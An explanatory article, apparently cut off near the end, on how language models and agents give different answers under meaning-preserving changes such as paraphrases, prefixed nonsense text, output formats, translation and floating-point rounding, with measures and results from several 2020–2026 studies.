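# When Correct Answers Break under Small Changes: Robustness of Language-Model Agents to Perturbation

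## What it means for a correct answer to be fragile

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, take in text and produce text. A perturbation is a change to what a model receives or computes that should make no difference to the result, such as a change in the phrasing of a question, the layout of a form, the name of a software tool, or the order in which a chip adds up numbers. A model is robust to the extent that it keeps giving correct results despite such changes. Researchers make them on purpose to see whether behaviour shifts, and ordinary use produces them by accident. Attacks, in which somebody searches for the input that will do the most damage, are a separate subject.

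Suppose a school-arithmetic test contains this question: "A baker makes 48 rolls, sells two thirds of them in the morning and half of the remainder in the afternoon. How many are left?" A model correctly answers 8. Somebody then rewrites the question in ten ways without changing the answer, for example by moving the 48 to the end of a sentence or turning the afternoon sale into a subordinate clause. The model gets seven versions right, but for the other three it answers 16, the number of rolls left at midday. Its original answer was correct, but didn't show that it could reliably solve the problem. Real tests contain many such questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly answered 76.3% of a set of questions about common misconceptions as originally worded, but only 58.5% in every wording.

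### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability of coming next is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again with the longer text. A high temperature evens the probabilities out, and a low one concentrates them on the leading token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, a procedure known as greedy decoding.

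Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but it can make a small shift in probabilities look large. Suppose that at some point in the model's answer to the baker's problem, two tokens have probabilities of 51% and 49%. Greedy decoding picks the first token every time. If a rewording changes the probabilities to 49% and 51%, it always picks the second instead, and all the later text builds on that choice. Random sampling would have produced nearly the same mixture of answers before and after the rewording.

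Greedy decoding also does not guarantee that two runs of the same input will match. Computers round the numbers they work with, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of addition, and a busy server may change that order from one request to the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times at temperature zero and still saw outcomes vary. They attribute such variation to rounding, the number of requests a server processes together, and the scheduling of operations on the chip. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, so ordinary sampling may account for part of the variation in those models.

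An agent is a language model that works in a loop. At each step the model reads the record so far and requests an action, such as a web search or a database query. The result is added to the record, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. The scaffold is the software that runs the loop and supplies the instructions, tools and memory. The trajectory is the full record of one run, with its instructions, reasoning, actions and tool results in order. In τ-bench, one of the two tests that Rabanser and colleagues used, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. Because each tool result becomes input for the next step, a single different action changes what the agent reads from then on.

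### One correct answer is one draw

An item's correctness probability, *p*, is the chance that a model answers it correctly over repeated runs under stated conditions. These conditions include the exact wording, the surrounding text, the decoding settings, the scaffold and the hardware. A single run is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability 1 − *p*.

Benchmarks usually report single-run accuracy, the share of tasks solved when each is tried once in one wording. Over hundreds of items, this is a fair estimate of the average correctness probability in that wording, because luck on one item tends to cancel luck on another, but it is a poor guide to any particular item. A model with *p* = 0.3 on a question will still answer it correctly nearly one time in three. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, then after one correct answer there is still a 25%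 chance that *p* is below one half. Five correct answers in a row are better evidence, though a model with *p* = 0.55 would produce such a run about 5% of the time. Because a model that succeeds once may not succeed dependably, some evaluations report pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed.

Repeating the original question narrows down *p* for that wording only. Each of the ten rewritten versions of the baker's question has its own probability of a correct answer, and seven right answers out of ten could come from very different sets of probabilities. If *p* is 0.7 for every wording, including the original, then the rewriting changed nothing, and asking the original question ten times would also have produced about three errors. If *p* is close to 1 for seven versions and close to 0 for the other three, then the wording decides the outcome, and the same three versions will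 fail again when rerun. One run per version cannot separate these possibilities. Separating them requires a rerun control, which repeats the unchanged input to measure how many errors appear with no perturbation.

Faghih and colleagues dealt with the problem by using deterministic decoding, which rules out random sampling as the cause of the differences they saw. That makes wording a more likely explanation, though not a certain one for models that run on a company's servers, where the rounding effects described above can persist.

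### Rerunning, rewording and changing the task

Much confusion about robustness comes from treating all changes in a model's output as the same. A change that occurs when the input is identical is rerun variation. Rabanser and colleagues call the absence of this variation consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p̂* of its runs, they score its outcome consistency as (2*p̂* − 1)². The score is 1 if all runs agree, 0 if half succeed and half fail, and 0.36 if four in five succeed. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the score measures how repeatable the outcome is, not how good it is.

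A meaning-preserving perturbation changes the input but not the correct answer. Examples include paraphrases and new layouts and, for an agent, a date in another format, a renamed tool parameter, or a database that returns its columns in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to such changes by dividing accuracy under perturbation by accuracy without it, capping the ratio at 1. This ratio can hide changes in individual answers, because gains on some items offset losses on others. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, then lose eight of those and gain eight that it had missed when the questions are reworded. Accuracy is 80% both times, so the ratio is 1, but 16 items have flipped from correct to incorrect or the reverse, a flip rate of 16%. The harmful flip rate counts only items that were correct at first, so it is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

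Some edits change the task itself, so the answer should change too. If the baker sells a quarter of the remainder in the afternoon instead of half, 12 rolls are left, and a model that still answers 8 has failed to account for the edit. Paraphrase tests cannot detect this failure, since a program that ignored its input and always printed 8 would pass all of them for the baker's question. Changing 48 rolls to 60 is a mixed case because the method stays the same but the right answer moves from 8 to 10, so the output should change but still be correct.

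In practice, it can be hard to tell a rewording from a new task, because a paraphrase may change the question's meaning. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write their paraphrases, discarded those that shared too many words with the original, and ran two automatic equivalence checks on the rest. Human annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic procedure on 98.0% of the misconception questions but on only 92.4% of those from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. On the pairs where they disagreed, a model that changes its answer may be reading the question correctly.

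The effect of doubtful paraphrases on measured fragility seems to depend on the model. One test measured the share of GSM8K questions on which the original answer and the majority answer across paraphrases differed in correctness. Keeping only the paraphrases that a second, independent judge model (GPT-5) also accepted reduced this share from 13.7% to 13.1% for the small LLaMA-3 8B, and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Doubtful paraphrases can therefore account for a fair part of a strong model's apparent fragility, because its true errors are few, but they make little difference to a weak model's figures.

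### Paths and results

Two runs of an agent can differ without either being wrong. The divergence point is the first position or step at which their trajectories differ, and runs that diverge can still reach the same result. For example, an agent asked for a refund may check the fare rules before looking up the booking in one run and after looking it up in another, then pay out the same sum in both.

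Rabanser and colleagues compare the paths agents take in two ways. They compare the mix of actions, ignoring order, and they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, relative to the length of the longer sequence. Across repeated runs of the same task, the mix of actions was considerably more consistent than their order. Variation in order makes an agent harder to audit, but it is weak evidence that the result is at risk.

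The following table compares a successful run with a later run of the same task, for instance one with reworded instructions.

| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| **Same path** | Stable success: the same actions in the same order, and the correct refund | Slip on the same route: the same actions in the same order, but a wrong amount in the refund |
| **Different path** | Harmless detour: other actions or another order, and the correct refund | Harmful divergence: the run leaves the earlier route and ends in a wrong refund or none |

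The study of fragility centres on harmful divergence. In these cases, the earlier success depended on a condition that should not have mattered, and when that condition changed, the agent took a different course and failed. Harmless detours, in which the agent changes course but still succeeds, matter mainly as a contrast. They include recoveries, where the agent goes off course and then returns. Counting every changed trajectory as a failure would greatly overstate the problem.

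Whether a run counts as a slip depends on how finely one records the path. If the record lists only kinds of action, such as "look up booking, issue refund", two runs can match and still pay different sums. If it contains every token, the wrong amount is itself a departure from the earlier path, so the run counts as a harmful divergence with a very late divergence point. Such errors matter in practice, since wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation that Rabanser and colleagues found in τ-bench. When a model answers a single question without tools, its written reasoning counts as the path and its final answer as the result.

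### History

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced an organised way to test language software that distinguishes edits that should leave an answer alone from edits that should change it. Its method, CheckList, is adapted from software engineering. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline. A directional test makes a change with a known expected effect, such as adding "You are lame." and checking that the program does not rate the tweet as more positive. Swapping locations changed the outputs of five sentiment classifiers in 6.4% to 20.8% of cases, and Google's commercial classifier failed the test with added insults 34.6% of the time. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to generative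 models, changing only the prompt's layout. It varied separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options on 53 classification tasks, and measured the spread, which is the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest reported swing was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The median is a better guide than the much-quoted 76 to what a user of those models would have experienced. Format could also change which of two models ranked higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in another format about 14% of the time.

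Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. In a separate test, adding one clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer cut performance by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Later work weakened the evidence from altered numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for the fact that versions of the same problem are not independent, and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions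 had systematically larger numbers, and that the harder arithmetic explained half of those eight cases. They did not retest the irrelevant clauses. All of these scores describe older systems. The classifiers date from 2019 and 2020, the layout study used LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, and the newest models in *GSM-Symbolic* were GPT-4o and the first o1 models.

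## How rewording and irrelevant text turn correct answers wrong

Rewording every question in a benchmark usually moves a model's average score by a few points at most, but the individual answers are much less stable. The model gets some questions wrong that it had answered correctly and others right that it had missed, and these changes largely cancel in the average. Two sets of experiments from 2026 show this for single answers, given without tools or an agent loop. One set reworded the questions, and the other put meaningless text in front of the unchanged questions.

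### Rewording the question

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on samples from four benchmarks. SimpleQA (1,129 questions) covers short, often obscure facts, and TruthfulQA (511) covers common misconceptions. GSM8K (989) contains school arithmetic, and MATH-500 (152) contains harder competition mathematics. The models ranged from Qwen-3 0.6B, an open Alibaba model with only 0.6 billion parameters, to GPT-4.1.

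Each prompt asking GPT-4.1-mini for a paraphrase included one hint. Some hints specified a structural change, such as reordering clauses, using a safe synonym, or switching between active and passive voice. Others specified a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. The word-overlap filter removed any paraphrase with an overlap of 80% or more, measured relative to the shorter text. In the two equivalence checks, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate small model tested whether each version implied the other. On GSM8K, an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question passed the filter and both checks.

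The researchers graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and mathematical answers as correct or incorrect. A question's majority grade is the grade that occurs most often across all its wordings. The following table defines the main measures and applies them to a model that answers the baker's question correctly in its original wording and in seven of ten paraphrases.

| Measure | Which questions it counts | Does the baker's question count? |
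|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Correct in the original wording | Yes |
| Mismatch rate | The original grade differs from the majority grade | No |
| Harmful flip rate | Among questions correct in the original wording, those whose majority grade is not "correct" | No |
| Conflict rate | At least two different grades across the wordings | Yes |
| Accuracy on at least one wording | Correct in one wording or more | Yes |
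| Accuracy on every wording | Correct in all wordings | No |

Accuracy averaged over the wordings mostly stayed within about five points of the original, and the largest change was 7.3 points. Qwen-3 0.6B had both the highest mismatch rate, 23.3% on MATH-500, and the highest conflict rate, just over 47% on GSM8K.

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed, even though its results on many individual questions did. It answered 38.3% of 1,040 questions correctly in the original wording and 38.4% by majority grade. But it got wrong 11.3% of the questions it had first answered correctly (about 45) and answered correctly 7.2% of those it had first missed (about 46).

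On the two factual benchmarks, a change between a wrong answer and "I don't know" also counts as a mismatch. Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on TruthfulQA with no change in accuracy. Its flip rates imply that about 22 of 385 questions went from correct to not correct and another 22 went the other way. The remaining 45 mismatches were changes between wrong answers and abstentions, so the mismatch rate is about twice the rate at which correctness changed. The mathematical benchmarks grade answers only as correct or wrong, so every mismatch there is a change in correctness. For Qwen-3 0.6B on MATH-500, 18 of 129 questions went from correct to wrong and 12 went from wrong to correct.

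The harmful flip rate isolates the losses. These are the rates for some of the models, in percent:

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 32.4 | 21.1 | 10.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 32.6 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning | 40.6 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Recall of obscure facts was the most fragile skill. LLaMA and Qwen each answered fewer than 50 SimpleQA questions correctly before the changes, so a few items can shift their high figures substantially. GPT-4o answered more than 200 correctly, so its figure is more reliable. Many of its losses may be abstentions, though, which are a much smaller problem for users than confident errors. Under rewording, its share of wrong answers also fell, from 24.4% to 18.1%, while its share of unattempted questions rose from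 55.8% to 65.6%.

However, the majority rule makes these rates lenient. A question that fails in four of ten wordings does not count as a harmful flip, yet a user who types one of those four gets a wrong answer.

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-3, each with and without long written reasoning, and found that the average mismatch rate fell as model size grew. Reasoning also helped, but not on every kind of question. It cut the 8-billion-parameter model's harmful flip rate on TruthfulQA from 9.4% to 3.7%, but raised the 32-billion-parameter model's mismatch rate on SimpleQA from 15.0% to 20.5%. A likely explanation is that reasoning can catch a mistake in logic or arithmetic but cannot supply a fact that the model recalls poorly.

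### Right in one wording, right in all

GPT-4.1 originally scored 38.3% on SimpleQA. When the questions were reworded, it answered 49.2% of them correctly in at least one wording and 25.0% in every wording. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 19.8%, 31.0% and 7.6%. Faghih and colleagues treat the highest figure as an estimate of what a model knows and the lowest as an estimate of what it knows reliably. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess the answer to an open question, so even one correct answer is strong evidence that it knows the answer.

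Both figures depend on how many wordings the researchers try. As they add wordings, accuracy on every wording can only fall or stay the same, while accuracy on at least one wording can only rise or stay the same. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, it would get all of them right 77% of the time with five wordings and 60% of the time with ten. A model with only a 10% chance per wording would get at least one right 41% of the time with five wordings and 65% of the time with ten. Results on real wordings are not independent, since a model that knows a fact well will tend to produce it however the question is put, so the effect is weaker in practice but still present. A study with 20 paraphrases per question will therefore tend to report a wider gap between the two figures than a study with five, and the two studies' figures for accuracy on every wording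 are not comparable.

The same problem arises within the study when the researchers tighten their filter by requiring a second judge model to accept each GSM8K paraphrase. The average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.4 to 7.3 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.4 with GPT-5.4-mini. Having fewer paraphrases would by itself narrow the gap somewhat. The appendix also gives conflicting values for GPT-4.1's accuracy on every wording of GSM8K, 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another, so the factual benchmarks are the safer source for this measure.

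### Asking the model to reword the question itself

If a model often succeeds on some wording of a question, showing it several wordings at once might help. Faghih and colleagues tested this on a subset of SimpleQA by prompting models to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give a single answer. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, including GPT-4.1 (from 39.4% to 41.8%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (from 9.2% to 12.3%), but fell for GPT-4o (from 20.9% to 18.4%).

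The share of wrong answers also rose in all six models that improved, although the researchers describe self-paraphrasing as a way to remove noise. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because the model attempted most of the questions it had previously declined. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19% to 15%. Qwen-3 8B gained 1.3 percentage points in correct answers and 28 in wrong ones. GPT-4.1 provides the best evidence for the method, since its wrong answers barely increased (from 50.0% to 50.2%), but its gain of 2.4 points in correct answers is small. Self-paraphrasing seems to have made most of these models more likely to answer, with little sign that it made their answers more reliable. A fairer comparison would include a prompt that encouraged the model to attempt every question without paraphrasing it.

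### Do the paraphrases change the question?

The main objection to paraphrase tests is that rewording may change a question's meaning, so that a different answer is correct. This is a serious problem for some studies. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had two 7-billion-parameter models, from Mistral and Qwen, reword school science questions for each other. Accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower on the reworded questions. But the automatic checks tested only whether each paraphrase was non-empty, different from the original and long enough, and a manual inspection found paraphrases that had added or lost information. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the drop comes from the answering model and how much from the paraphrasing one.

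The checks by Faghih and colleagues are much stronger, and five human annotators tested them. Besides the agreement rates for TruthfulQA and GSM8K given earlier, the annotators agreed with the automatic procedure on 96.9% of the SimpleQA pairs and 94.6% of the MATH-500 pairs. Still, the GSM8K results show signs of faulty paraphrases. Averaged over all wordings, accuracy on GSM8K fell by between 4.3 and 6.4 points for 12 of the 13 models, whether the model's original accuracy was 63% or 95%. Such similar losses are better explained by a small set of paraphrases that no longer have the original answer than by a weakness in the models, since weaker models would be expected to lose more. The annotators disagreed with the procedure on 7.6% of GSM8K pairs, which is enough to produce a drop of that size if most of those paraphrases were defective.

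A few bad paraphrases affect the majority grade less than the average, because the good ones outvote them. GPT-4.1's majority accuracy on GSM8K was only 0.4 points below its accuracy on the original wording, while its average accuracy across wordings was 4.3 points below. Changes from wrong to correct answers also count against the objection. Distorting a question will often make a correct answer wrong but should rarely make a wrong answer correct, yet GPT-4.1 gained about as many SimpleQA questions as it lost. Some paraphrases may clarify a badly written original, but that probably doesn't explain all 46 gains.

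Navarro Carranza suggests that models may have seen benchmark questions in training and memorised the exact text, so that rewording breaks the match. Memorisation could account for some of the losses but, as Faghih and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain why rewording turns so many wrong answers right. Meaning drift probably inflates the drop in average accuracy on GSM8K and can account for much of the small mismatch rate of strong models there. But it is a poor explanation for answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right on factual questions, where the paraphrases passed human review most often.

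### Meaningless words before the question

Adding irrelevant text without changing the question avoids the problem of drift. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long strings of invented words before benchmark questions. They generated a vocabulary of 10,000 random lowercase strings of three to eight letters, such as "nwz" and "grfogdm", excluding English words, and drew ten different 10,000-token blocks of text from it. The model received one block as a separate message before the question. Nothing in the block could help answer the question or change its meaning.

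The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from specialists), and a verified version of SimpleQA. The researchers used 190 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from each of the others. They ran every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, using each of the ten blocks twice. This let them estimate the probability of a correct answer to each question in both conditions, whereas Faghih and colleagues had a single deterministic answer per wording.

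Let *s*ᵢ₀ be the correctness probability of question *i* with no added text, and *s*ᵢⱼ its correctness probability after block *j*. With *M* blocks, the average change for the question is

Δᵢ = (1/*M*) Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ − *s*ᵢ₀

A negative value means that the added text hurts. The change in the benchmark score is the plain average of Δᵢ over all *N* questions, so gains and losses offset each other. Instability is the average size of the change, regardless of direction:

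Instability = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail Degradation looks only at the questions that suffer most. It sorts the questions by Δᵢ, takes the worst 10%, rounded up to *m* whole questions, and reports their average loss:

Worst-tail Degradation = −(1/*m*) × (sum of the *m* lowest values of Δᵢ)

Here is an invented example with five questions.

| Question | Without added text | With added text | Change Δᵢ |
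|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

The benchmark score is 62% in both conditions, even though the model went from nearly always right to mostly wrong on question 1. Instability is (0.50 + 0 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 5 = 0.24, so accuracy on a question changed by an average of 24 percentage points. A tenth of five questions rounds up to one, so Worst-tail Degradation is the loss on question 1, which is 50 points.

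Instability measures the effect of adding such text at all, but it misses part of the effect of the particular text because Δᵢ averages over the ten blocks first. A question that one block makes easier and another makes harder by the same amount therefore counts as stable.

The table below shows the MMLU-Pro results in percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of what chance alone would produce from the Instability and Worst-tail Degradation scores.

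| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
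| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's overall score did not change, yet its score on the 50 worst-affected questions fell by almost 20 points on average. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of all movement, so most answers hardly changed. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models tested with reasoning off, with Instability of at most 4.9 points and Worst-tail Degradation of at most 12.2 points on any benchmark. Mistral Large 3 did worst, losing 53.2 points on its worst tenth of GPQA questions. That tenth contains only 19 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the model also lost 51.6 points on its worst tenth of SimpleQA.

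The average sometimes changed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fast Google model, gained 8.5 points on GPQA when thousands of nonsense words came before the question, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA. Low Instability can also be misleading when a model has few correct answers that could turn wrong. GPT-4.1's Instability on Humanity's Last Exam was just 1.0, but it answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly to begin with.

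All of these runs had reasoning switched off or, for gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at its lowest setting. The researchers did this to separate the effect of the added text from that of a long reasoning trace. The table therefore covers models in their quickest mode, while people often choose a slower one for difficult questions.

### How the answers change

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare GPT-5.4's correct and incorrect answers to questions on which GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the errors that appeared with the added text were calculation errors, such as bad arithmetic or miscounting. On SimpleQA, nearly all the new errors were false facts. For example, GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as the runner-up in its 2018–19 Champions League group when it saw the question alone, but named Napoli after the nonsense words. Calculation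 errors made up only 36.8% of the MMLU-Pro errors that disappeared with the added text. Another 21.1% came from answering a different problem from the one posed, compared with 6.3% of the errors that appeared. For example, when asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, the model chose Z, which is not a vowel, without the added text and correctly chose E with it.

One arithmetic example shows how fragile a correct answer can be. GPT-5.4 had to choose the value of 22 / 2 + 9 from a list of options, and it began its reply with "19" both with and without the added text. Without the text, it then worked out in its explanation that 11 + 9 is 20 and switched to the right option. With the text, its explanation ended with 11 + 9 = 19, leaving the initial mistake uncorrected.

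The affected questions differed almost completely from model to model. The researchers correlated the changes Δᵢ for every pair of models, and the average correlation was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. They also listed the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions that each model lost most on. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on either list. The result averaged 0.09, where random lists would give about 0.05. Noisy measurement cannot explain this, because each model's set of vulnerable questions was stable across its own runs. When the researchers split those runs into two halves, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.73 on average for MMLU-Pro.

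Removing fragile questions therefore can't make a benchmark safe, because a list compiled with one model is almost no help in predicting which questions will be fragile for another. Poorly written questions aren't the cause, since three other models' ratings of ambiguity did not correlate with the changes. The best available predictor was the model's own uncertainty. Its answers tended to change more on questions that it answered inconsistently without the added text, though in either direction.

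Text more ordinary than the invented words had similar effects. The researchers tried random tokens from many languages, unrelated web pages, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions. All three changed GPT-5.4's answers, and the conversation produced the highest Instability. That test is much like ordinary use of a chatbot, when someone asks one question after another in a single conversation. The changes correlated across types of text at 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so to some extent the same questions were at risk whichever text came first.

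### Length, reasoning and training

Even 10 tokens of nonsense caused measurable changes. As Zhang and colleagues extended the text from 10 to 10,000 tokens, Worst-tail Degradation kept rising for GPT-5.4 but levelled off after 100 tokens for GPT-5.5. Length also affected which questions had worse results. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with short text therefore poorly predicts which answers will fail when a long document precedes the question.

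Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low increased its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 81.2% to 87.9% and sharply reduced both Instability and Worst-tail Degradation, almost to GPT-5.5's levels. Further increases helped less, and going from medium to high effort did not reduce Worst-tail Degradation for either model. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors, but it still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered a different problem from the one posed.

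Older models benefit from an instruction to think step by step. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's Worst-tail Degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. The smaller gain on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, matches the pattern that Faghih and colleagues found for paraphrases.

Higher accuracy does not always bring steadier answers. Zhang and colleagues ran models themselves on MMLU, an older benchmark, with 1,000 tokens of added text, and recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct option. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, the further training raised accuracy from 58.5% to 78.5% and Worst-tail Degradation from 24.5 to 40.7 points. For Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose by 1.3 points and Worst-tail Degradation rose from 13.7 to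 21.3. Confidence may explain some of this increase in degradation, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option will show a large change whenever its preferred option changes. The comparison covers only small models answering without reasoning, so extending it to large ones would be rash.

### Formats and languages in office work

Benchmark questions have short answers that a program can check, but much commercial use of language models involves longer texts, where two different answers can both be correct. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, studied such tasks at ServiceNow, a company that sells workplace software. They started with 420 computer problems of the kind a company help desk handles, such as a proxy server that blocks file synchronisation. GPT-4.1 generated material from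 each problem for four tasks: summarising a support case, summarising a support chat, answering a question from documents, and filling in a form from a written request.

The researchers gave 11 models the original prompts and altered versions. General changes affected spelling, spacing, punctuation, tone or phrasing. Positional changes moved the instructions, documents or list items within the prompt. Format changes replaced free-text output with a structured notation such as JSON, YAML or XML. For the language tests, the researchers either translated the whole prompt into one of eight languages or language varieties, or kept the instructions in English but used one language for the material and another for the required answer.

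GPT-4.1 judged whether each new output differed in meaning from the original one. If it did, the researchers checked whether any measure of quality had also changed, such as completeness or faithfulness to the source. The robustness score is

Score = 1 − (share of outputs that changed in meaning) × (share of those that also changed in quality)

If 50 of 100 outputs change in meaning and 15 of those also change in quality, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. The score counts improvements in quality as well as losses, so it measures how much the output varies but not whether it gets worse.

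As a control, each model received the identical prompt twice. The average score across models was 94.3 out of 100, so nearly 6% of outputs changed in both meaning and quality without any perturbation, even though the temperature was zero wherever the models allowed it. The average score fell to 85.5 with general changes, 84.0 with format changes, 82.1 with mixed languages, 79.2 with full translation and 76.3 with positional changes. The largest fall was close to 40 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with mixed languages.

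The overall ranking favours models whose outputs repeat well, because the overall score averages the rerun control together with the five kinds of perturbation. GPT-5.2 came first with 91.0, and Ministral 3 8B, a small model from Mistral, came third with 89.4, ahead of the far larger gpt-oss-120b. But Ministral scored 98.3 on identical prompts and averaged 87.5 on altered ones, a fall of nearly 11 points, while GPT-5.2 fell by less than 3, from 93.3 to 90.6. The perturbations therefore account for most of the variation in Ministral's output but less than half of the variation in GPT-5.2's.

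Averages across formats hid some complete failures. Ministral scored 96.3 when the prompt asked for Markdown and 58.0 when it asked for YAML. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, scored 35.0 on XML, and Gemma 3 12B produced no valid XML at all. GPT-5.2 stayed between 90 and 92 on every format. Being unable to write XML is more a missing skill than a lack of robustness, but a company that feeds the output into other software will see the same kind of breakdown.

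The language results need more caution. Linguists checked the translated instructions, but nobody checked the machine translations of the support cases and chats, so some of the lower scores may reflect bad translations. This study had weaker safeguards against meaning drift than Faghih and colleagues did, and it ran its reasoning models at their lowest setting.

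## How one changed token can change the final answer

In the ServiceNow tests, nearly 6% of outputs changed in both meaning and quality when a model received the same prompt twice. The smallest cause of such changes is rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Most software can tolerate an error in the last digit of a number, but in a language model such an error can lead to a different word, then to different reasoning, and sometimes to a different answer. A paraphrase can change the answer in the same way, though it presumably shifts the model's scores for possible next words much more than rounding does.

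### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store numbers with limited precision. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart, and the computer rounds any result between them to the nearer one.

Because of this rounding, the order of a sum can affect its result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is just over halfway between 1 and 1.0078 and rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32 the two orders give the same result.

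A model computes its scores from very long sums. The graphics chips (GPUs) that run it split each sum into parts, add up the parts in parallel and then combine them. The split depends on the type and number of chips and on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Someone who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get slightly different scores because other people's requests arrived at the same time.

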